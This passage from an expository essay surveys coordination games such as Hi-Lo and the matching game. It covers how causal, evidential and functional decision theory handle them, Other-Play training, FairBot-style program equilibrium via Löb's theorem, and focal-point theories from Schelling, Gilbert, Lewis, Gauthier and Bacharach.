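The same difficulty arises in practice when programmers train artificial agents to cooperate. An agent that learns by playing with copies of itself can adopt any convention, because its copies will share it, but an agent from a separate training run may have adopted a different one. In a standard illustration, two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Copies can settle on any of the nine and get 1 every time. Two agents that have each settled on one of the nine at random have only a one in nine chance of matching.

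A training method called Other-Play is designed to prevent this. While an agent trains, the method randomly renames the options that its partner sees, using only renamings that leave the payoffs unchanged. Choosing any of the nine better levers now produces a match only one time in nine, so each is worth about 0.11. The tenth lever is worth 0.9, because its different payoff means that no permitted renaming can move it. The agent therefore learns to pull the tenth lever, which earns slightly less than it could get with a copy of itself but much more than it would get by guessing with a separately trained partner. In Hi-Lo, the same method leads to High, because the payoffs distinguish the options. In the plain matching game nothing distinguishes them, and no strategy does better than one half.

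The label-free coordination problem is a general form of this task. The goal is to find a training method that works for agents who all use it but share no names for their options. Other-Play does not fully solve the problem, because it can itself produce ties between policies. Suppose two players play the matching game twice and see the result of the first round before the second. If they match in the first round, both can repeat their choices or both can switch. Each policy guarantees a second match, and neither depends on a label, so Other-Play rates them equally. But if one agent has learned to repeat and the other to switch, they will fail to match in the second round whenever they matched in the first.

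One remedy is to add a rule for choosing among such policies. If every agent has the rule, this solves the problem as stated, but the agents then depend on a shared way of breaking ties, like the duplicates who both chose heads because it came first in the alphabet. Repeating a successful choice may seem more natural than switching, but both policies earn the same payoff, so a rule that favours repeating must rely on something other than payoff.

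## Pairs that follow different decision theories

Two agents who follow the same theory can fail to match because they break ties differently. If one follows CDT and the other follows FDT, they may also be making different calculations. How well they do depends largely on whether either player thinks that her choice bears on her partner's, assuming that each knows the payoffs and which theory the other follows.

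In a mixed pair, a player often has no reason to think her choice is linked to her partner's. As Noah Topper notes in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, an FDT player who faces a CDT player in the prisoner's dilemma holds her partner's act fixed, just as CDT does. EDT gives the same recommendation if her act is no evidence about her partner's. In Hi-Lo, all three theories then recommend the best reply, which is High if her credence that her partner plays High is above one third.

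The table applies this to every pairing. Its last column distinguishes published arguments from results calculated from the three formulas. The published arguments concern duplicates, players who project their own choices onto others, or the prisoner's dilemma.

| Pair | What each believes about the other | Hi-Lo | Matching game | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT and CDT | Each has a credence about the other's choice and holds it fixed | High-High if both credences are above 1/3, Low-Low if both are below, otherwise a mismatch | A match if both credences in heads are above 1/2 or both are below | Standard best-reply reasoning |
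| EDT and EDT | Each is certain that the other will choose as she does | High-High | Heads and tails tie; they match if they break the tie alike | Al-Nowaihi and Dhami for Hi-Lo; calculation for the matching game |
| FDT and FDT | Each is certain that the other runs her procedure, including its tie-breaking rule | High-High | A match | The twin argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, with new payoffs |
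| CDT and EDT | The EDT player thinks her choice is no evidence about his | As for CDT and CDT | As for CDT and CDT | Calculation |
| CDT and FDT | The FDT player knows that his choice does not depend on her procedure | As for CDT and CDT | As for CDT and CDT | Topper's rule for the prisoner's dilemma, with new payoffs |
| EDT and FDT | Both regard the choices as independent | As for CDT and CDT | As for CDT and CDT | Calculation |
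| CDT and EDT, with a supposed link | The EDT player thinks a match equally likely whatever she does; the CDT player's credence in High, or in heads, is 0.2 | EDT plays High, CDT plays Low: a mismatch | CDT says tails; EDT has a tie and matches only if she breaks it towards tails | Calculation |

When two players follow different decision theories but choose independently, each makes the best reply to their credences about the other, as CDT recommends, so they can fail to coordinate just as two CDT agents can. If she has a credence of 0.4 that he plays High and he has a credence of 0.3 that she does, then she plays High, he plays Low, and they get nothing, whichever theories they follow.

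Learning her partner's theory is not enough for a player to predict what he will do, either. A CDT player whose partner follows FDT cannot infer that he will choose High from the fact that FDT recommends High to duplicates, because he knows that she is not running his procedure. He will choose his best reply to whatever he expects her to do, so she must still work out what he expects, as she would with another CDT player. In the plain matching game, both may remain at a credence of one half and match only half the time, unless something such as a focal point gives them a shared expectation.

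### The pairs as causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues represent these differences with "mechanised" causal graphs. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each player's choice and for the payoff, with arrows for causal influence. A mechanised graph adds a node for the rule that produces each of these, such as the decision rule that produces a player's choice.

They draw two such graphs for players with identical source code. In the physical graph, the code is a common cause of both players' rules, and no arrow runs between them. In the logical graph, an arrow runs from the agent's rule to her twin's, on the view that changing how the code compiles would change it for both.

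Among the three theories, the choice of graph matters only for FDT, because intervening on the agent's rule changes the twin's choice only in the logical graph. MacDermott and colleagues note that choosing a rule instead of an act is not enough for twins to cooperate, because an agent who does this with the physical graph still defects.

If the players in a mixed pair have nothing in common, neither graph has a path from one player's choice to the other's, and the three theories agree. The theories can disagree again if the choices have a weaker common cause. In the forgotten lesson, EDT recommended High although the agent thought her partner was only 20 per cent likely to play it. If her partner follows FDT and, like her, thinks she is 25 per cent likely to play High, he plays Low. She plays High, and they mismatch because EDT counts the lesson as a link between their choices and FDT does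 not.

The theories also require different evidence about the pair. An EDT player could watch earlier pairs like hers and count how often both players chose High and how often both chose Low. A CDT player would ideally want an experiment that assigned choices at random. MacDermott and colleagues know of no comparable method for an FDT player.

### Related reasons for choosing High

One can object that players with different theories are not independent. EDT and FDT recommend High to duplicates for nearly the same reason, which is that a match on High yields 2 and a match on Low yields 1. If this reasoning persuades an EDT player, that seems to be some evidence that it will also persuade her FDT partner. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) argues more generally that agents should treat their functional similarities as evidence about each other's behaviour. In its "embedded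 equilibrium", a counterpart to the Nash equilibrium, behaviour is stable and optimal given how similar the agents actually are.

The players would not need to be very similar. In Topper's prisoner's dilemma, players get 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. If the players choose alike 80 per cent of the time, the expected payoff is 5.8 for cooperating and 5.2 for defecting. Below 75 per cent, defecting is better. Hi-Lo has no such minimum if the players are equally likely to match whichever option one of them chooses.

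It is hard to show that the similarity extends to the choice itself. An EDT player reaches High by comparing 2 with 1 only if she already thinks her partner's choice is correlated with hers, and an FDT player only if he already thinks her choice depends on his procedure. If both doubt that their choices are linked, their similar reasoning leads each to a best reply, which may be Low.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that even agents who follow the same theory may use different decision procedures. They may model the problem differently, notice different evidence, or approximate ideal reasoning in different ways. He is mainly concerned with bargaining, where a player may gain by making her demand independent of the other player's. Nobody gains from such independence in Hi-Lo, so one of his reasons for expecting it does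 not apply there, but the players may still reason differently.

Two players can also agree without either's choice depending on the other's. Two students who add up a column of figures by different methods will usually get the same total, but a slip by one would not have changed the other's total. If it is certain that an EDT player and an FDT player will both choose High, each can predict the other's choice, and High is a best reply to it even if the choices are independent. Dependence affects a player's decision only if she is unsure what the other will do. She then needs to know whether he would also have played Low if she had, and she can't infer that from their having similar reasons for High.

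### Three cases

A CDT player who knows that her FDT partner will choose High should choose High too, because it is then worth 2 to her and Low is worth 0. But she can't infer his choice from his theory alone, since it also depends on what he believes about her. Suppose he thinks it 60 per cent likely that she runs his procedure, and expects her to choose Low if she doesn't. High is then worth 1.2 to him and Low is worth 1, so he chooses High. If she knows that he believes this, she also chooses High and both get 2. If he had known that she followed CDT, and still expected CDT players to choose Low, he would have chosen Low.

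Suppose an FDT player has a CDT partner who expects her to play Low and so plays Low himself. If his expectation comes from watching other people, it does not depend on her decision procedure. FDT then recommends Low, which gets her 1, because High would get her nothing. Her following FDT does not lead him to play High, even though FDT would serve two duplicates better than CDT would.

But an FDT player's choice depends on why her partner expects Low. He might instead have reached that expectation by working out what her procedure returns. If it had returned High, he would have expected High and played it. Under FDT, High is then worth 2 and Low 1, so she plays High, and a partner who had worked this out correctly would not have expected Low.

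In the third case, the partner predicts her choice before making his own and then matches his prediction. Suppose he is right with probability *r* whichever option she takes. EDT values High at 2*r* and Low at *r*, and so does FDT if he makes the prediction by analysing her procedure. Causal decision theorists disagree among themselves about such cases. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, identifies four positions on problems in which each option is best if an almost perfect predictor has predicted it. Applied to Hi-Lo, they give these verdicts:

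| Causal theorists | What decides the choice | Verdict in Hi-Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Arntzenius, Gustafsson | The payoff of each option if the prediction is right | High: 2 against 1 |
| Wedgwood, Gallow, Podgorski, Barnett | The sum of each option's payoffs under both predictions | High: 2 against 1 |
| Spencer, Fusco | Nothing further; both options are permissible | High or Low |
| Joyce | How likely the agent initially thinks she is to take each option | High or Low |

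Arntzenius and Gallow agree about Hi-Lo, but they disagree if Low gives her 1.5, instead of nothing, when her partner plays High. With a correct prediction, High still gives her 2 and Low gives her 1, so Arntzenius's rule selects High. Her possible payoffs now sum to 2 for High and 2.5 for Low, so Gallow's rule selects Low. His rule is equivalent to choosing the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to play High or Low, which game theorists call the risk-dominant option.

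The theories disagree in a different way if the predictor tells her what he will do. In a rather artificial example, her partner plays High if he predicts that she would play High even after hearing him say "Low", and otherwise he plays Low. He announces his choice truthfully before she makes hers. If she hears "Low", CDT and EDT both recommend Low, because she now knows his choice. FDT is updateless on the account that MacDermott and colleagues give, so it still compares whole rules. If the partner predicts correctly 90 per cent of the time, a rule of always playing High averages 1.8. A rule of matching his announcement averages 1.1, because she gets 1 when he predicts her correctly and 2 when he doesn't. FDT therefore recommends High even after she hears "Low", although she is then certain to get nothing.

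### Agents that read each other's source code

If the players are programs, each may be able to read the other's source code before choosing. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) starts with a program by Tennenholtz that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither designer could gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is a "program equilibrium". But adding a comment to one program's code is enough to end the cooperation.

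A program called FairBot doesn't need identical code. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots might seem bound to defect, since each appears to be waiting for the other. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists guessed wrongly at first, or guessed cooperation for a bad reason. In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p* is true", it can prove *p*. The argument has four steps:

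1. Let *p* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If *p* is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate. So if *p* is provable, it is true.
3. The system can prove this conditional statement by examining the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *p*. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

This assumes that the programs can search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. Critch proved a version for programs that search only proofs of up to *k* characters. Suppose the system can prove, for every *k*, that if the statement *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. If *f* grows fast enough, the system can also prove *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. In a proof system with efficient encoding, *f* only has to grow a little faster than the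 logarithm of *k*. Two FairBots with large enough limits therefore cooperate. Differently written programs also cooperate if each one cooperates on finding a proof that the other will, and searches further when the other's code is longer.

According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized this kind of reasoning in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and automated proof writing for pairs of programs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) cites Oesterheld's argument that programs can also cooperate by simulating each other, which takes less computation than using proofs.

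Critch sees a challenge to CDT here. FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so one FairBot cannot defect while the other cooperates. Yet if two FairBots print their answers in separate rooms, a causal theorist might say that each should defect, because changing one printed answer would have no effect on the other. DiGiovanni points out that a CDT agent can still use such programs, because her choice of which program to submit causally affects an opponent that reads it. In Hi-Lo the apparent conflict disappears, because High is the best reply once a program has proved that its partner will play High.

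However, the proofs do not explain why the programs should be written to play High. If "cooperate" becomes High and "defect" becomes Low in FairBot's code, two such programs play High. But a programmer could also write a program that plays Low if it can prove that its partner plays Low, and otherwise plays High. By the same theorem, two of those play Low and get 1 each. Both programs play whichever option the programmer made conditional on a proof. The payoffs in Hi-Lo give the programmer a reason to make that option High, but those in the matching game give no reason to choose heads over tails.

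Two programmers might choose different programs. Suppose a heads program outputs heads if it can prove that its partner outputs heads, and otherwise outputs tails. It is paired with a tails program, which outputs tails if it can prove that the heads program outputs tails, and otherwise outputs heads. To prove that the tails program outputs heads, the heads program would have to prove that the tails program's search for a proof fails. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that any statement is unprovable in it, because this would amount to proving its own consistency. The tails program has the same problem. Neither search succeeds, even with no limit on the length of proofs, so the heads program outputs tails and the tails program outputs heads, a mismatch that occurs even though each has complete access to the other's code.

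In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues discuss an alternative that looks for a pair of choices consistent with both programs' instructions. They object that there are often several such pairs, or none. For example, if two programs are each told to copy the other's answer, heads-heads and tails-tails are both consistent. LaVictoire and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that cooperates unconditionally. Defecting against such a program helps in the prisoner's dilemma but not in a matching game, where no player can gain by exploiting another. They caution that their setting is artificial, since it requires a perfectly reliable exchange of code and perhaps impractically long computations.

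### Winnings as a test of the theories

Topper simulated a population of 10,000 agents playing his prisoner's dilemma. A third always cooperated, a third always defected, as CDT recommends, and a third followed FDT. Each agent received a signal about its partner's type that was correct 90 per cent of the time. FDT agents initially cooperated if the signal indicated another FDT agent and defected otherwise. In the first generation, their expected payoff was 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. After the 100 rounds in each generation, the simulation copied 1 per cent of the agents, favouring high earners, removed 1 per cent, favouring low earners, and reassigned 0.1 per cent to random types.

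FDT agents came to dominate. When the signal was correct 60 per cent of the time or less, they always defected and did no better than CDT agents, but an accuracy of about 65 per cent was enough to give them an advantage. They also overcame a large initial CDT majority, but only when agents changed type at random. Without those changes, CDT agents kept their majority of about nine to one.

Topper also tested a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see whether the million is there. FDT spread quickly when the predictor was 99 per cent accurate, and in three of six runs with random prizes and accuracies. In a third game, agents tried to guess two thirds of the average guess, and the population settled at about 78 per cent FDT and 22 per cent CDT. The CDT agents ignored one another when predicting the average. Topper concedes that this is a shallow version of CDT, since causal reasoners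 can model each other without thinking that they influence each other.

He did not simulate Hi-Lo, where the result would depend on what the CDT agents expected. If they expected High, everyone would play High and FDT would have no advantage. If they expected Low, FDT agents could gain by playing High with each other, but they would first have to identify each other. With only these two types and a signal of type that is 90 per cent accurate, playing High in response to an "FDT" signal is worthwhile only once FDT agents make up about 12 per cent of the population. In any case, DiGiovanni doubts that selection favours theories like FDT, because agents benefit when others can observe their commitments, and CDT already recommends making such commitments when they are beneficial.

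Yudkowsky and Soares argue more directly from how much agents win. They observe that someone who switched judiciously between CDT and EDT could do better than someone who always followed either one, and they take this to count against both as theories of rationality. Weatherson thinks such comparisons prove little, because for almost any two theories, each does better than the other in some cases.

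His example is a game in which EDT does worse than Gallow's version of CDT. The player sees a coin toss and says "Up" or "Down". A demon who has predicted her strategy, but has not seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. If the coin lands heads, every theory recommends Up, which pays 40 if the demon guesses correctly and 400 if he doesn't. If it lands tails, her expected payoffs are:

| | Demon predicted Up on tails | Demon predicted Down on tails |
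|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

EDT recommends Down because 44 is more than 34. But a player who says Up on heads and Down on tails reveals how the coin landed, so the demon guesses correctly and she averages 42. Gallow's rule recommends Up because 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44. The demon then learns nothing and has to guess at random, so she sometimes wins the 400 and averages 127.

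Weatherson does not conclude that Gallow is right. EDT would have the higher average if the prize of 400 were below 60, yet the two theories disagree only about what to do on tails, when that prize is no longer available. The same caution applies to Hi-Lo, where FDT duplicates always get 2 each while CDT duplicates may get 1. That difference partly reflects the partner's theory, since a CDT player whose partner will play High also gets 2.

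Weatherson exempts theories such as the one that Levinstein and Soares defend, which do not evaluate an act only by what can still follow from it. If being rational means having the best procedure, then the average winnings of people who have a procedure are relevant evidence. He thinks that such theories face other objections, particularly when a generally reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake. This happens with the partner who announces "Low". An FDT player who always plays High averages 1.8 with him, but whenever she hears "Low" she knows that he has predicted her wrongly, and she gives up a guaranteed payoff of 1 by playing High.

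## Whether a focal point gives a reason to choose it

In the plain matching game, the payoffs are the same whether players match on heads or tails, so they need something outside the payoff table to match reliably. Schelling thought that people find it in details the table leaves out. His leading example is a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. The husband cannot simply go where his wife is likely to go, because she will go where she expects him to go. They need a clue that each can rely on the other to use. A focal point is the option indicated by such a clue. It lets each person settle on "what the other expects him to expect to be expected to do".

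In Schelling's account, a focal point is usually prominent, and it should also be unique. The couple cannot meet at the lost-and-found counter if the store has several. Houses may be the most prominent things on a map, but if there are three, two people who both head for a house have only a one in three chance of meeting. A single crossroads would then be a better choice, even if both noticed the houses first. Prominence also depends on who the players are. Schelling remarks that only people who know mathematics well would naturally meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular area.

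### Three ways for an option to stand out

An option has "primary salience" for an agent if it comes first to her own mind, and "secondary salience" if she expects it to come first to her partner's. Larrouy and Lecouteux (2018), in *Choosing in a Large World*, give the example of two people who must meet somewhere in Paris at noon. A Parisian may think first of the restaurant where she usually has lunch, but if she knows only that her partner is another Parisian, she has little reason to expect him there. She may instead choose Châtelet–Les Halles, the main commuter station, because she thinks it will come first to his mind.

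An option can also stand out because it follows from a good rule for matching. When Schelling asked people to name any positive number, they tended to say 3, 7, 13, 100 or 1. When he asked them to name the same number as each other, the most common answer was 1. The rule "name the smallest" gives only one answer, whereas "name your favourite" gives many, so people can match on 1 even if it is nobody's favourite and nobody expects it to be. Geurts (2015) notes that players may not notice the option they settle on until they start looking for a common criterion.

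The agent should predict what will come first to her partner's mind if he doesn't know that he is in a matching game. If he is also trying to match, she should look for a rule that he is likely to find too.

### Gilbert's argument

None of this shows that perfectly rational players should choose a focal point. Gilbert (1989), in *Rationality and Salience*, argues that they have no reason to. In her main example, a kidnapper holds two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each has four buttons, coloured red, blue, yellow and purple. They go free if they press the same colour and die otherwise. While they wait, both hear a radio report about a presidential birthday party at which the tablecloths, clothes and food are all red. Red now stands out, and this is common knowledge. Her argument runs as follows:

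1. Salience does not change the payoffs. Matching on red would free the captives, but so would matching on blue.
2. Sally therefore has a reason to press red only if she has a reason to expect Joe to press it.
3. Joe likewise has a reason to press red only if he has a reason to expect Sally to press it.
4. That red stands out to both of them does not by itself imply that either will press it.
5. When Sally tries to predict Joe by reproducing his reasoning, she finds only his question about what she will do. Salience alone therefore gives neither of them a reason to press red.

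Gilbert says that using probabilities instead of certainties doesn't help. Sally could start with a high credence that Joe will press red, but without further evidence she could just as well start with a high credence that he will press another colour. If she knows from experience that people tend to choose whatever stands out, she does have a reason to press red. But Gilbert asks whether rational players could work out what to do without that extra fact about people.

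Two variations reinforce her point. In one, the radio announces that Sally is "salience-shy" and avoids whatever stands out. Joe then has a reason to avoid red, and because Sally knows this, so does she. In the other, the radio announces that both captives have a phobia of red and will avoid it at any cost. This makes red stand out more than any other colour, but it can hardly be a reason to press red. On Schelling's definition, red is not a *focal* point here, because nobody expects anyone to choose it. But a definition that includes this expectation cannot also explain why rational players should have it.

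The philosopher Jane Heal argued that the captives have a reason to choose the colour that stands out, because doing so is the only way, or the most reliable way, for them to match. Gilbert replies that they would also match if they both pressed blue. This seems a little unfair to Heal, since the captives have no way of aiming at blue together. But Gilbert also grants that if anything can help them, it must be salience, and points out that this doesn't show that salience does help.

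### Lewis on tendencies and precedents

Lewis's *Convention* defends the platitude that conventions govern language, even though people came to use words as they do gradually and without explicit agreement. Salience is part of his explanation of how such conventions begin. He proposed that each player expects the others to choose the salient option as a last resort, when they have no better reason for choosing anything, and therefore chooses it herself. According to Gilbert, he did not assume that salience directly gives people a reason to act.

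Even a weak expectation that the other player will choose the focal point can give a reason to choose it. Suppose Sally thinks that one person in ten would press red on impulse and that everyone else would press a button at random. Her credence that Joe presses red is then 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325, compared with 0.225 for each of the other colours, so red is her best reply. If Joe has the same beliefs, he presses red too, even if neither of them has the impulse. Gilbert finds this disturbing, because everyone might choose red for good reasons while wrongly believing that the others act on impulse. She thinks it more likely that people feel drawn to what stands out and see no reason to resist. They may then mistake this pull for a requirement of reason.

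Lewis's theory also used precedent and common knowledge. If Sally and Joe had matched on red before, each might take this as evidence that the other would press red again. If each also knew that the other drew the same inference, their shared memory would also support expectations about each other's expectations. Cubitt and Sugden, who reconstruct the theory in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), emphasize that Lewis modelled the players' reasoning explicitly. But Gilbert maintains in *Rationality, coordination, and convention* (1990) that even a successful precedent doesn't help players who have only their rationality to rely on. Even if both players remember pressing red, neither has a reason to press it again unless she expects the other to. Gilbert suggests that they may need the kind of commitment that an agreement creates.

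Gilbert's conclusion is therefore compatible with Lewis's explanation of how people match. Lewis assumes that the players have a belief about how people tend to behave, and Gilbert shows that they could not have derived it from common knowledge of rationality. Most people do have such beliefs about strangers.

### Gauthier's two trains

In 1975, Gauthier tried to show that rational players can use salience even without such a belief. His example, as Sugden recounts it, takes place in 1910. A woman is travelling from Leicester to London, and a friend has agreed to meet her train. They realize, when it is too late to communicate, that two trains arrive at the same time, a Midland train at St Pancras and a Great Central train at Marylebone. Neither cares which station they use, but both know that the Midland carries more passengers.

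Gauthier agreed with Gilbert's first premise, that rational players cannot treat the number of passengers as a reason, because it makes no difference to their payoffs. But they can redescribe their options as seeking whatever stands out, which means choosing the Midland, or ignoring it and picking a train at random. If both seek it, they are certain to meet; otherwise they meet half the time. The redescribed game has one best equilibrium, like Hi-Lo, so Gauthier could apply his principle of coordination to it.

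In one respect, the new game is easier than Hi-Lo, because picking at random, unlike playing Low, is never the better choice. Under CDT, an agent should seek salience if she gives any credence to her partner doing so. This seems to close the gap in Gilbert's argument with almost no assumptions about the partner.

However, Gauthier's description leaves something out. *Is Selecting By Salience Rational?* objects that a player could also choose the *least* salient option, or whichever option would most remind Tony Blair of Paris. With two trains, the least salient option is simply the Great Central. Adding it to Gauthier's two options gives the following chances of meeting:

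| | Partner seeks salience | Partner picks at random | Partner avoids salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek salience | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pick at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Avoid salience | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

Seeking and avoiding salience are now symmetrical, and the players face the original matching game again. They could reply that seeking salience is the more salient policy, but this uses salience to justify following it.

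Gilbert objected instead that the players would do well if both redescribed the game in Gauthier's way, but neither has a reason to do so unless she expects the other to. Besides objecting to the principle itself, Sugden doubts that Gauthier has stayed within individual rationality, because Gauthier's players ask what "we" need to solve "our" problem. Sugden thinks this amounts to the meeting of minds that Schelling had already described, reached less directly.

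Sugden thinks the detour is unnecessary, because Gauthier never justifies the rule that rational players must ignore everything except the payoffs. Schelling rejected the rule on practical grounds, holding that a theory of how one *should* play must give advice "at least as good as what people can do without" it. A theory that uses only the payoffs must treat the two railways alike, so its followers meet only half the time. Less sophisticated travellers who both think of the busier railway do better.

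Sugden breaks Schelling's practical case into three claims: choosing what stands out is good advice for one person, given how others already behave; it becomes better advice as more people follow it; and everyone does better if all follow it than if nobody does. Gilbert could accept all three, since she agrees that following salience would solve more problems. But the first depends on knowing how people behave, and the third is about what everyone should do together. Neither gives Sally a reason to press red if she knows only that Joe is rational and asks only what she herself should do.

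### Bacharach's frames

Bacharach made Gauthier's idea of redescribing the options more useful by including in the model of a game how players describe, or "frame", their choices. A player can choose an option only under a description she has. If she sees nine triangles and a circle and cannot tell the triangles apart, she can decide to mark the circle or to mark *a* triangle, but not to mark a particular triangle that her partner will also recognize.

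Suppose two players each see three identical red blocks and one blue one, in no particular order, and win if they take the same block. Each has three descriptions to act on: "any block", "a red block" and "the blue block". If a description fits several blocks, the player takes one of them at random. Their chances of matching are:

| | Partner: any block | Partner: a red block | Partner: the blue block |
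|---|---|---|---|
| Any block | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A red block | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| The blue block | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |

If both players use the same description, they are three times as likely to match by choosing "the blue block" as by choosing "a red block". This doesn't depend on blue being more striking, since a single red block would be the better choice if the colours were reversed. Unlike Gauthier's redescription, the table includes the option of avoiding what stands out, which here means taking a red block. That option is worse because it leaves the players with three blocks to choose from.

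The advantage disappears with one red block and one blue. Each description then fits exactly one block, so two players who share either description are certain to match. Gilbert makes a similar point about the radio: the colour the announcer has just mentioned stands out among several, but if there are only two, the other is equally distinctive as the colour *not* mentioned. Frames therefore help players choose among three red blocks and a blue one, but not between heads and tails. For that, players need a further convention, such as the custom of saying "heads" first.

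Even with four blocks, frames do not fully answer Gilbert. They turn the matching game into a Hi-Lo game, where common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee the better match. If the agent is certain that her partner will take a red block, taking a red block gives her a one in three chance of matching and taking the blue one gives her none. Bacharach used team reasoning to get to the better match, since "the blue block" is the best choice for the pair. Sugden considers the redescribed puzzle less troubling than the original, because it is easier to see why players should choose the best match than why they should choose the conspicuous one.

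Sugden also notes that Gauthier's players choose how to describe the game, which raises the question of why they should both choose the same description. Bacharach instead takes the descriptions available to each player as given. This makes his account easier to test, but the result then depends on what people notice. Suppose the agent sees a small scratch on one of the red blocks. "The scratched block" now fits exactly one block, as "the blue block" does. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that her partner has noticed the scratch, and that he will take the blue block if he hasn't, the scratched block gives her at most a 30 per cent chance of matching, and the blue one gives her at least 70 per cent.

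### What a focal point does under each theory

Under CDT, a focal point matters only if it changes the agent's credences about her partner. In the blocks example, if she is sure that he will take either the blue block or a random red one, she should take the blue block when her credence that he takes it is above one quarter. With nine red blocks, the threshold is one tenth. A little evidence that people prefer the odd one out is therefore enough, and less is needed as the number of similar alternatives grows.

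Some of this evidence can come from the agent herself. Larrouy and Lecouteux point out that if a visitor thinks of the Eiffel Tower first, this suggests that other visitors do too. A causal decision theorist can accept this inference because the visitor notices what stands out before she chooses. The evidence changes her unconditional credence about her partner, and she doesn't have to treat her own act as a sign of his.

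EDT and FDT can also challenge a premise of Gilbert's argument, the players' "influence-independence". She argues that a good result from both players' doing something is no reason for one player to do it, because "his doing it cannot itself ensure that the other does it". When the players are duplicates, EDT and FDT deny that a player lacks a reason just because he cannot ensure the other's choice. But exact duplicates do not need a focal point to coordinate, because they break ties in the same way.

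A focal point is more useful when the partner is similar to the agent but not identical. Suppose the partner will adopt whichever description the agent adopts, but will make any random choice independently. Choosing "the blue block" then has an expected value of 1, and choosing "a red block" has an expected value of 1/3. EDT recommends the blue block whatever the agent originally expected the partner to do. FDT does too if the same procedure selects the description for both players. CDT still recommends it only if the agent's credence that the partner will choose it is above the threshold. So when the players' choices of description are linked, the choice follows from the frame under EDT and FDT, although it does not follow from common knowledge of rationality.

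The link must also cover what the players notice. Two robots might run the same program, but either may have a camera that cannot detect colour. Under the rule "take the block with the odd colour", a robot with a faulty camera sees four blocks that look alike and takes one at random. If there is an 80 per cent chance that both cameras work, the robots match with probability 0.8 + 0.2/4 = 0.85. If the blocks are in a row that looks the same to both robots, the rule "take the leftmost block" makes them match every time. FDT therefore recommends the leftmost block, even though the odd-coloured one stands out more to a robot with a working camera.

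### Rival focal points

A precedent can support more than one choice. In an example that *The Ambiguity of Precedent* (2012) quotes from Lewis, a telephone call is cut off, and the callers will reconnect only if one phones back while the other waits. They have been cut off before, but this time the other person made the original call. Suppose Ann made the call last time and phoned back, and Ben made it this time. Ben should phone back if the rule is "the original caller phones back", but Ann should if the rule is "Ann phones back", and both rules fit the precedent equally well. If each player is equally likely to follow either rule, they reconnect half the time, which is no better than if each had tossed a coin.

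Any precedent resembles a new situation in some respects and differs from it in others, so the players also need a shared sense of which resemblances matter. For this reason, Sugden treats salience as fundamental in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*. If he is right, Lewis's appeal to precedent cannot replace salience, because players will learn the same lesson from the past only if they already find the same similarities salient.

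More information can also weaken a focal point. In another of Schelling's problems, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 have to divide a $25 tax without communicating. Their incomes suggest a split of $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people switched to an equal split. Each added fact may have been a reasonable basis for sharing the tax, but together they made it harder to predict which one the other person would use.

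### Partners from different cultures

In the Paris example, Larrouy and Lecouteux suggest that someone who knows nothing about her partner should go to the Eiffel Tower, because almost everyone knows it. This is good advice for a visitor, but whether a Parisian should follow it depends on what she expects other Parisians to do. Suppose that 80 per cent of her possible partners are Parisians and the rest are visitors, who always go to the tower. If all Parisians go to the tower, she is certain to meet her partner there. If they all go to Châtelet, she has an 80 per cent chance of meeting him by going there too. She should go to the tower if she thinks that more than 37.5 per cent of Parisians do. This is another game with a better and a worse match, so the place everyone recognizes is not necessarily where everyone will go.

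Schelling discusses the more extreme case of strangers on other planets. In 1959, the physicists Cocconi and Morrison proposed searching for their radio signals at about 1,420 megacycles, the frequency at which neutral hydrogen emits radio waves. Every astronomer in the universe should know this frequency, and hydrogen is the most abundant element. The proposal doesn't rely on human customs, but the senders would still have to consider hydrogen the obvious choice. Knowing the same physics doesn't guarantee this, just as Gilbert's captives can both know that red stands out without having a reason to press it.

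### Options without shared names

A focal point can remain when the options are renamed if it depends on a pattern. Suppose one player sees three red blocks and one blue, while her partner sees the same blocks as three green and one yellow. They see no colour in common, but they can still match if each picks the odd one out. If every block were a different colour, there would be no odd one out. As Larrouy and Lecouteux point out, the bare description of a matching game does not distinguish between the strategies, so a player who has only that description cannot state a rule that favours one of them.

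Unequal payoffs could substitute for names. Schelling considered a game like that of the two trains, but with a small consolation prize. In Sugden's version, a match pays 5, and a player who chooses the Midland while her partner chooses the Great Central gets 1 instead of nothing. Schelling thought players could use this difference as an excuse, if not a reason, to meet at the Midland's station. Under CDT, the clue itself carries some weight here, because a player should now choose the Midland if her credence that her partner will choose it is above 4/9, rather than 1/2. But if each player is confident enough that the other will choose the Great Central, both will still choose it and meet there instead.

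Schelling concluded that theorists cannot discover by reasoning alone how well people can match. Two players' success depends on which features they both notice and treat as clues, and theorists can find this out only by observing people play.

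## How well people and language models match on focal points

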